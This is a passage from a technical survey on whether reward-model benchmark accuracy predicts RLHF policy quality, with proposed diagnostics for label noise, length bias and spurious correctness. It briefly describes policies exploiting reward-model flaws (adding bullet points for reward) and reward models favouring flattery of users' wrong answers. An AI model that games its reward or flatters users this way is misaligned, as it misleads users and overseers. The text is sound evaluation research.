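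The experiment used a weak policy on purpose, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. With stronger policies, results on the seven tests also stopped correlating with each other. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87 between benchmark scores and policy quality.

For PPO, they trained the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. They plotted the results without giving a correlation, but the published scores are enough to calculate one:

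| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the 3 trained on flipped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the 9 strong ones that matched the policy | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The positive correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and policy performance after PPO depends entirely on three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped labels. The worst of these picked the right response for only 6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing, and PPO training with it lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. Almost any test, including RewardBench 2, could detect a failure like that.

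Among the other 14, the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. Three were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored between 69.4 and 72.9, the highest of all 17, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. The nine in the last row were built on Tulu models, and their training data included the preference data that supplied the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Two more were also built on Tulu models but trained only on unrelated preference data, and their policies averaged 57.0 and 58.5.

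Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. Lineage must mean more than a shared pretrained model here, because Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base.

It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. The three Llama-based reward models gave the three best results in best-of-16 selection from this same policy, so they could judge its initial responses well. Their rankings may have become worse as PPO changed the policy, or the scale and spread of their scores may have been poorly suited to PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained, but that change would compensate only for scores about a third too small. Runs with GRPO would be a better test because it removes differences in scale.

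Shang and colleagues found weak correlations on a larger set of training runs. They used RLOO to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and repeated every combination three times. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and gold gain stayed below 0.4, even with their harm-aware version of accuracy, and was negative in some settings. They saw similar trends with different prompts, with another gold reward model, and with a GPT model judging the policies.

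With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Repeated low correlations across settings make a strong true correlation less likely, though the settings are not fully independent.

### Who judges the policy

Most of these experiments use another reward model or an automatic test to judge which policy is best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. It introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with sampled answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

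They then took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the policy generated 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest was the preferred response, and one from a randomly chosen rank was the rejected response. They trained on these pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where those policies and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes.

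Accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' Arena scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones was less predictive overall, although accuracy on the maths questions was fairly predictive. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could rank 20 language models correctly by overall quality. Accuracy on this task had almost no correlation with how well the reward model trained a policy. A reward model can rank the models correctly by averaging its scores over thousands of responses, while DPO depends on how it scores individual ones.

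The 0.77 correlation is a rough estimate. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for Frick and colleagues having compared many measures and reported the best. Two of the nine, the Athene reward models, also have a large influence. They came from a team that included several of the same researchers, and they produced the two best policies. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* lists each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts. The correlation between these accuracies and the Arena scores is 0.71 for all nine models, but only 0.28 without the Athene pair.

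The policies were also close in quality. The best had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the model they started from.

Chatbot Arena users supplied both the benchmark labels and the final judgments of the policies, so any preference they share affects both. They may share a preference for longer responses. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel reached 59.8% accuracy on the hard prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the scores' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones did not change.

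*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar overlap. Its 2,830 pairs test whether a reward model prefers the response that suits a particular user. A language model wrote each preferred response to meet a list of that user's criteria and each rejected response to avoid meeting them. Ma and colleagues report that scores on these pairs predict best-of-n and PPO results much better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. But they judged the policies by the same user criteria, which probably explains part of this advantage.

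The pairs also don't fully isolate personal taste. Ma and colleagues normally gave the reward models no information about the user, yet the best one chose correctly in up to 75.9% of cases. Human reviewers also gave the preferred responses higher scores for general helpfulness, at least 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore score well above chance by recognising the generally better answer.

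The choice of judge matters most in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which reports that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older language model, trained to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, then used them in PPO. For relevance, for example, accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%.

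The final judges were three more reward models, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These accuracies are barely higher than those of the best reward models under test, so the judges' errors could easily have changed which policy ranked first.

Chance could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues looked for the best policy over many combinations of reward model and training length. If 20 reward models were all equally good for training policies, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only 5% of the time, and the best policy would usually come from a reward model with middling accuracy. They give no correlation coefficient, which would have used all the results instead of only the best ones.

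One suggested explanation is that highly accurate reward models overfit, but their accuracy was measured on test data, where overfitting should lower it. Another possible explanation is how much the rewards vary. For relevance and completeness, the reward model used to train the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality it gave less variable rewards, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

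### A flipped-label reward model with an ordinary score

Malik and colleagues also ran their 17 reward models on PPE and two other benchmarks. The results include a comparison that they don't discuss. Two of the reward models have the same base model, preference dataset, learning rate and number of epochs, but one belongs to the group trained on flipped labels:

| | Original labels | Flipped labels |
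|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| PPE, right and wrong answers | 59.2% | 54.5% |
| RM-Bench | 65.9% | 56.4% |
| RewardBench | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 55.5% | 41.4% |
| Average after best-of-16 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Average after PPO | 60.7 | 56.4 |

The reward model trained with flipped labels was only 0.3 points less accurate at predicting human votes, but PPO with it raised the policy's average score by 2.3 points instead of 6.6, about two thirds less. Although this comparison covers only one pair of reward models and PPO results vary between runs, it is the clearest published case of accuracy on human preferences missing serious damage from wrong labels.

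Scores fell on all four of the other benchmarks, including a 14-point drop on RewardBench 2. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are noisy, and many are between two good answers that differ mainly in style. The other benchmarks mostly compare a good response with one that has a definite fault. A developer's own held-out split is usually more like the Arena votes, so a stable score on it should be less reassuring than a stable score on RewardBench 2.

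### Equal scores, different policies

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They compared RRM-32B, a model built for this purpose, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model. The two had nearly equal accuracy on all three benchmarks, but Lai and colleagues also checked whether the reasons behind the correct verdicts were sound:

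| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| The same, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| The same, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-8B was then trained with reinforcement learning in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on maths, coding and general tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated badly.

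Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict reached for unsound reasons "spurious correctness". In their example, a reward model compares two responses to a user who is upset after a failed presentation, one sympathetic and the other a clinical lecture. The model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can earn more reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

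To find correct verdicts with mismatched reasons, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's reasons matched it. The "fidelity score" is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. RRM-32B gave the correct verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but its reasons didn't match in 59% of those, so its fidelity score is 30.6%.

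Lai and colleagues correlated accuracy and fidelity with the average score of the trained policies on eight tests. The analysis covers seven reward models: RRM-32B, two Qwen3 models and four further-trained versions of those two. The fidelity score looks far better than accuracy, but much of the difference comes from RRM-32B. The last two columns leave it out, using the published scores of the other six:

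| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy predicted the quality of the six remaining policies reasonably well, but it failed on the one reward model that was accurate for bad reasons. That failure matters because developers most need a warning about this kind of reward model, though one case can't show how common the problem is.

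The fidelity score also sometimes moved in the opposite direction from policy quality. Ordinary training on correct verdicts lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. For Qwen3-8B, the same training raised fidelity by 0.9 points and lowered the policy's average by 0.5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

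There can also be more than one good reason for the same verdict on a pair. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any judge tested, at 1.6% to 5.6%. This is unsurprising because it also wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. The method can't be used on ordinary reward models because they give no reasons.

### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues varied the test set to find out what makes accuracy more predictive. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the test prompts matched the task. Best-of-n results in maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. This pattern did not hold for PPO, where results in maths had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy on maths prompts and 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together,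 so errors on one kind of prompt can affect the policy's answers to another.

Wen and colleagues also tried test responses from different language models. Responses from the policy itself gave correlations of 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, while responses from Vicuna-7B gave 0.70 and 0.53. Most of the differences between sources were small compared with their uncertainty, and they conclude that responses from the policy may be unnecessary.

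That conclusion may not extend beyond randomly flipped labels. The reward models in that study were trained on similar pairs with different amounts of noise, so none had a particular weakness on the policy's responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the trained reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set.

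The quality of the responses mattered as well. For PPO, pairs of high-quality and middling responses were the most predictive. This makes sense because, as the policy improves, the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. This is harder to explain because best-of-n depends on how the reward model ranks the best responses. One possible explanation is that random flips add noise at every level of quality, so a reward model that ranks middling responses badly probably ranks the best ones badly too.

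Using five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The larger benefit was that the uncertainty around these figures fell by more than half.

Five responses need more labelling than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets that required the same number of pairwise comparisons, using simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but with quickly diminishing returns when the total number of comparisons was small. For PPO, more responses per prompt had no clear advantage over more prompts.

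Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories could be more informative than its average score. They rescaled the scores for categories such as coding and maths to make them comparable, then gave more weight to each reward model's low scores. This raised the best correlation with Arena scores from 0.77 to 0.80. The idea is plausible because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, but with nine reward models, an improvement of this size could easily be due to chance.

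### Why the correlations disagree

Part of the disagreement is statistical. A correlation shrinks when the reward models are all similar in quality, even if the benchmark works just as well. If the correlation is r over a wide range and the standard deviation of the benchmark scores falls to a fraction u of its old value, the new correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same. With r = 0.87, halving the standard deviation lowers the correlation to 0.66, and cutting it to a quarter lowers it to 0.40. A benchmark can therefore separate good reward models from bad ones and still be little help in choosing among the top five.

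A narrow range of benchmark scores can turn a positive correlation negative only by chance. Frick and colleagues chose their reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and developers may have tuned some of them to that benchmark. Selection and tuning would each make the order at the top of the leaderboard more likely to be misleading. A narrow range also doesn't explain the low correlations in Shang and colleagues' experiment, because they chose reward models with widely different RewardBench 2 scores.

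The optimiser probably explains more of that result. Frick and colleagues' DPO procedure, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores. RLOO also depends on the size of the score differences, and it moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model ranked well at the start.

Training length and the choice of checkpoint also matter. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which hides any later decline, so a reward model that helps at first and then causes overoptimisation can look as good as a sound one. Such a decline was the main finding in the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the policy had moved too far from its starting point, so their results are mostly about early progress.

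Policy scores also vary by chance, which limits how well any benchmark can predict them. If half the variance in scores came from random differences between training runs, even a perfect measure of reward model quality would correlate with those scores at only about 0.71. Shang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging three runs.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Method | Judge of quality | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
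|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different flip rates | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best-of-n | Another of the ten | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Same | 10 | Same | PPO | Same | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Same | 17 | Same | PPO | Nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without three trained on flipped labels (Pearson) |
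| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 for PPE's human votes, negative for RewardBench (Pearson) |
| Chen and colleagues | Several training lengths for each of three criteria | T5 small, base and large | PPO | Three reward models | No coefficient; moderate accuracy did best |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4 (Spearman) |
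| Lai and colleagues | 7, all generative | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38; 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity (Pearson) |

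## Diagnostics that examine a single reward model

Most of the comparisons so far needed several reward models, and often a separate training run for each. A developer with one reward model, its usual test pairs and a policy to sample from can still measure much more than accuracy. Some of these measurements don't use preference labels, which helps when the labels are in doubt.

### Raw and standardised margins

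The mean margin is the easiest to calculate. Score both responses in each of the n test pairs and take

mean margin = (1/n) Σ (r_w − r_l)

Random label flips in the training data lower the mean margin early. In Wu's DeBERTa models, it halved at about 16% flips, when accuracy had fallen by only about two points. If a fraction ε of the test labels is also flipped, the measured mean is multiplied by a further 1 − 2ε, because each flipped label reverses the sign of a margin. Averaging the absolute margin |r_w − r_l| avoids this, since it doesn't depend on which response the label favours.

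However, margins also depend on the training recipe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how predicted probabilities under the Bradley-Terry loss can drift towards 1. Even after a reward model ranks a training pair correctly, widening the margin still lowers the loss, so a second epoch or weaker regularisation can raise the mean margin with the same labels. The mean margin is therefore comparable only with that of earlier runs that used the same base model, recipe and test pairs.

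Label smoothing can cause a particularly convincing false alarm. It discourages overconfidence by training towards a probability of 1 − ε for the preferred response instead of 1. The loss for a pair with margin m becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

which is exactly the average loss under random flips at rate ε. With 10% smoothing, the margins in an ideal fit shrink as much as they would with 10% flips, but the labels keep all their information.

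Dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins makes it independent of the scale of the scores. Unfortunately, it also removes most of what the margin adds to accuracy. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

accuracy = P(margin > 0) = Φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standardised margin is then just accuracy in different units. Converting the accuracies of Wu's DeBERTa models this way gives about 0.45 with clean labels, 0.43 at 10% flips, 0.38 at 20% and 0.33 at 30%. These are losses of 6%, 15% and 27%, almost the same as the losses in above-chance accuracy.

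The standardised margin has a small statistical advantage because it uses the size of every margin. If the margins are normally distributed, it estimates an accuracy near 67% as precisely from 2,000 pairs as counting correctly ranked pairs does from about 3,000.

### The shape of the distribution

Real margins aren't exactly normal. Wu found that the distribution was skewed to the right with clean labels, with a long tail of large positive margins, and became more symmetric as the flip rate rose, which fits the theory. A simple way to measure the change without depending on scale or labels is

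tail ratio = 95th percentile of |margin| / median of |margin|

Suppose the fit is ideal, with p = 0.99 for pairs in the tail and p = 0.6 for typical pairs. The ratio of tail margins to typical margins is 11.3 with clean labels, 6.5 with 10% of labels flipped, 5.6 with 20% and 5.2 with 30%. Most of the drop occurs between 0% and 10%, where accuracy hardly changes.

Nobody seems to have tested the tail ratio on real reward models. Estimation error would probably blur the ratio, because the error adds to small margins as well as large ones, and normally distributed noise alone has a tail ratio of 2.9. Label smoothing and a new test set with fewer clear pairs both lower the ratio, as flips do.

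### Accuracy within margin bands

Another check is to sort the test pairs by absolute margin, divide them into five equal bands, and calculate accuracy in each. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change the bands.

This can help distinguish a worse reward model from worse test labels. The table uses the earlier model in which gold and proxy rewards are normally distributed. Its last two columns have the same overall accuracy.

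| Margin band | Sound reward model, correct test labels | Noisier reward model, correct test labels | Sound reward model, 10% of test labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| Second | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| Third | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Fourth | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Largest fifth | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| All pairs | 80% | 74% | 74% |

The difference is even clearer in the most confident 5% of pairs, where the noisier reward model scores 98% and the sound one scores 90% on labels that include random flips. Random flips at rate ε limit expected agreement to 1 − ε in every band, so the disagreement rate in the most confident band is a rough upper limit on the flip rate. With 2,000 test pairs, the top 5% contains 100 pairs, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

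This limit fails if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes, because the most confident band may then appear highly accurate. If the labels don't share the reward model's bias, accuracy may drop in that band while staying high in the one below, a pattern that random errors shouldn't cause. Honest disagreement between annotators can also lower accuracy in every band. Wu's counts of confident predictions are the closest evidence from a flipping experiment, but they don't test whether the bands can identify the source of an error.

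### Accuracy among the best responses

A developer can check the responses that matter most for best-of-n selection by first sampling 32 responses from the policy for each test prompt and finding the score that the top four exceed. The developer then measures accuracy on the test pairs with at least one response above that score, which shows how often the reward model agrees with the label about responses that selection might return. This measure is stricter than Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy, which ignores only some mistakes below the policy's average reward.

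*Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides some evidence for concentrating on good responses. The study used rubrics as rewards and measured their accuracy against a reference judge on responses from Qwen3-8B and from the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base. Across rubric versions, accuracy on Qwen3-8B's responses ranged from 40.3% to 49.2%, and higher accuracy on those responses was associated with better reinforcement learning results. The study didn't test flipped labels, and rubric scores may behave differently from those of a Bradley-Terry reward model.

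Even a sound reward model will usually be less accurate on pairs of good responses than it is overall, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Treating that gap as a sign of degradation would therefore produce constant false alarms. It is better to compare the model's accuracy on these pairs with that of an earlier reward model.

If the test set has a full ranking of several responses per prompt, a developer can also record the labelled rank of the reward model's top-scoring response. In the earlier example with ten responses, three reward models each had 87% accuracy on pairs. The true rank of the top-scoring response was 1 for the model with low-end errors, 4 for the model with high-end errors, and 7 for the model with a bad favourite. Shang and colleagues define accuracy more coarsely, as the share of prompts on which the best response scores above all the others. Their measure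 would not distinguish between ranks 4 and 7.

### Reward spread, useful and harmful

Reward spread can be measured without labels by sampling eight or more responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts, then averaging the within-prompt variance of their scores. Normalising the scores first, as Razin and colleagues did, makes results comparable between reward models, but also makes them depend on how much average scores vary between prompts.

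The average can hide prompts on which the reward model barely distinguishes between responses, so it helps to count these too. A prompt could be counted if the standard deviation of its scores is below 5% of the standard deviation across all prompts. For rewards that can't exceed 1, Xie and colleagues counted groups of four responses that all scored above 0.95. They found this in all eight groups for their 8B probe, but in only one of eight for the 1.7B probe that trained a better policy. A routine check needs more than eight groups. A low spread also doesn't always indicate a problem, because a policy may give equally good answers to an easy prompt.

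A high spread isn't necessarily good either. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance between responses of different quality helps training, while variance between equally good responses harms it. In their example, a reward model scored answers to a request for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

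One proposal is to measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance t, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within t of each other. In the proposal's simplest theoretical case, quality levels are a distance s apart and noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. Every better response then outscores every worse one, so accuracy on pairs of unequal quality is 100%. Yet if responses are split evenly between two quality levels, quality contributes s²/4 to the reward variance and noise contributes s²/12, so a quarter of the variance is noise.

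Viswanathan and colleagues also grouped similar scores and gave each group a single reward. In training runs evaluated on instruction following and maths, this was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better. These results support their distinction between useful and harmful variance, but they didn't test whether specificity detects wrong preference labels.

### Edits that keep the meaning

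Developers rarely know which of a policy's responses are equally good, but a paraphrase should be about as good as the original. Suppose they paraphrase each sampled response and calculate the change in score, r(paraphrase) − r(original). If wording adds independent noise of equal variance to both scores, half the variance of these changes estimates that noise. Dividing it by the raw reward spread gives the share of the spread that comes from wording:

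wording share = variance of the score changes / (2 × reward spread)

For example, if the changes have a variance of 0.2 and the reward spread is 0.5, wording accounts for about 20% of the spread. Using the variance excludes any average preference for the paraphraser's style. This ratio is untested, but it should rise if label noise makes the reward model depend more on accidental features of the text.

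Better evidence supports a related check, which edits both responses in a test pair and measures the drop in accuracy. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Top reward models lost accuracy under many of them. Of seven conventional reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. In some cases a model still ranked the two responses the same way but its scores changed a lot, which could affect policy-gradient training.

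In RewardBench, a reward model can use formatting to tell correct maths solutions from incorrect ones. The correct solutions always put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than a conventionally trained one on each of the four categories of the original RewardBench. But a language model judge preferred the responses that the new model selected from 64 samples, and the responses of policies fine-tuned on such selections. The new model won up to 59% of these comparisons with the conventional one. Choosing the reward model with higher benchmark accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one whose responses the judge liked less. The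 judge had also written the paraphrases, so human judgements would be stronger evidence.

Some edits change the quality of a response. Typos can make an answer ambiguous, and a paraphrase can accidentally correct a mistake, so developers should read a sample of the edited responses before treating a drop in accuracy as a fault in the reward model. Paraphrasing won't reveal a preference for flattery if the paraphrase is just as flattering.

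### Length and formatting

Ordinary test pairs are enough for a first check on length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this measure for judges that evaluate answers about images:

length gap = accuracy when the preferred response is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A reward model that is 85% accurate when the preferred response is longer and 65% accurate when it is shorter has an accuracy gap of 20 points. If the longer response is preferred in exactly half of the pairs, this gap equals the difference between how often the reward model picks the longer response (60%) and the shorter one (40%). In that case, wrong test labels don't affect the gap as long as the errors favour neither length.

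A stricter version keeps only pairs in which length and formatting conflict with the label. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects human votes for the shorter response when the other is at least 1.3 times as long and uses at least as much Markdown. But this selection can concentrate labelling errors. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of pairs and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Then 31% of the labels that favour the shorter response are wrong, and a perfect reward model would score only 69% on those pairs.

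Regression uses all the pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits

log-odds of choosing response 1 = β_0 + β_1 × (length of response 1 − length of response 2)

so that β_0 gives the preference at equal length. On a test of utilitarian moral judgements, β_1 was between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At 0.1, ten extra tokens turn an even choice into a 73% preference for the longer response. Yet adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so accuracy gave little sign of a clear preference for length.

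Other features can go into the same regression. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Lamparth and colleagues also analyse several features at once, because they tend to occur together. Adding the preference label to the regression partly controls for quality, but less well when labels are wrong. If longer answers are better, noisier labels can make length look more influential even though the reward model hasn't changed.

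Pooling responses to different prompts can be misleading too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared each incorrect maths answer with a concise correct answer and a verbose correct one. An older DeBERTa reward model favoured the verbose answers, but several newer models penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove length bias. Yet one of the models that penalised verbose answers had a correlation of +0.27 between length and reward across RewardBench 2. Calculating the correlation within each prompt at least removes differences between prompts, and comparing equally correct answers controls for quality more directly.

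Correcting length bias had a modest effect on selection. Fein and colleagues removed a length-related direction from the reward models' internal activations. This reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on a set of chat prompts. With 64 samples per prompt, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On maths questions, accuracy after selection rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

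They tested hedging and flattery in similar ways. Adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test flattery, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has a language model rewrite responses to open-ended questions to add more of one feature, such as length or jargon. The language model then rewrites the result to remove the added feature, so that both versions share its style. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. For vague or jargon-heavy versions, they disagreed with people more than half the time. A strong preference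 for a feature therefore does not by itself show a fault.

Developers can also check which features would be amplified by selecting responses with the reward model. For each prompt, they compare the highest-scoring of 64 policy samples with the average sample on length, formatting, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several such differences on at least two policies.

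### How these checks should respond to wrong labels

The table gives the expected effects of errors in the training labels, assuming that the test labels are correct. Many of these are predictions from the theory rather than measurements.

| Check | Random flips | Flips on near ties | Systematic bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | Falls early | Should fall slightly, but nearly vanished in Wu's experiment | Can rise or fall | Tested with flipped labels |
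| Standardised margin | Falls with accuracy | Falls with accuracy | Falls with accuracy | Follows from accuracy if margins are normal |
| Tail ratio | Falls early | Probably rises | Can rise or fall | Untested |
| Accuracy by margin band | Falls most in the middle and upper bands | Falls most in the lower bands | May fall in the top band | Limited evidence from flipped labels |
| Accuracy among the best responses | Falls roughly with overall accuracy | May fall more, because good responses are often close | Falls if the bias overrates bad responses | Tested against policy results with rubric rewards |
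| Reward spread | Real differences shrink, but noise can hide this | May change little | Can rise | Tested against policy results, which were mixed |
| Score changes under paraphrase | Rise relative to the spread | Probably rise | May not change | Indirect evidence from training for consistency |
| Length and formatting | Reliance may rise, as in Wu's experiment | Reliance rises if annotators break ties by length | Changes if the bias involves these features | Tested with flipped labels, with limited evidence on selection |

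## Diagnostics that use trusted labels, repeated training or added noise

Wrong labels, label smoothing and a harder test set can all shrink reward margins, so a developer can't identify the cause from smaller margins alone. To tell these causes apart, the developer needs to compare against carefully checked labels, another reward model, or a copy of the same model trained with a known share of extra label errors.

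### Checking labels on clear pairs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that the noise rate generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. A response that wins 66% of its recorded comparisons might be preferred by 66% of annotators, or by 90% in a dataset where 30% of the labels are flipped, and someone has to look at the pairs to tell which.

The label flip rate is easiest to estimate from pairs in which one response has a definite fault. In an example from *CleanRM*, the user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM. Annotators should almost always pick the other response, so the share of recorded labels that favour the faulty one is close to the flip rate.

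Two people who can't see the recorded labels review pairs drawn at random from the training data. A pair is kept if both people name the same fault, and the review stops at 300 kept pairs. If 24 of the 300 recorded labels are wrong, the flip rate on such pairs is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%. If none are wrong, the rate is probably below 1%.

Ordinary pairs wouldn't work for this. *RMB* (2024), a reward-model benchmark, reports that its labels and those of earlier benchmarks agree with human annotators only about 75% of the time. Much of that disagreement is over pairs whose responses are close in quality, and it would hide a flip rate of 8%.

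The restriction has a price, because clear pairs reveal swapped columns and careless clicks but not mistakes that occur mainly on close calls. An experiment in *CleanRM* suggests that this matters. The researchers trained reward models on single responses labelled good or bad, with error rates that varied from one response to the next. On the HelpSteer dataset, a correction that assumed one error rate for all responses reached an R² of 0.10 on clean test labels. Estimating a separate rate for each response raised that to 0.34. (R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. Without any correction it was −0.19, worse than predicting the average.)

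### The calibration slope on trusted labels

Errors on close calls need a trusted set of ordinary pairs, drawn at random, with one careful choice per pair. The calibration slope on this set should rise when flipped training labels have shrunk the margins. If a is the slope, m a pair's margin and q = σ(a × m), the standard error of the slope over n pairs is roughly

1 / √(n × average of m²q(1 − q))

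The number of labels needed depends on the margins. Suppose that clean training would give normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1.5, which corresponds to 73% agreement with individual annotators. For an ideal fit to flipped labels:

| Training labels flipped | Expected slope | Trusted pairs for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | about 1,400 |
| 10% | 1.4 | about 440 |
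| 20% | 2.0 | about 140 |

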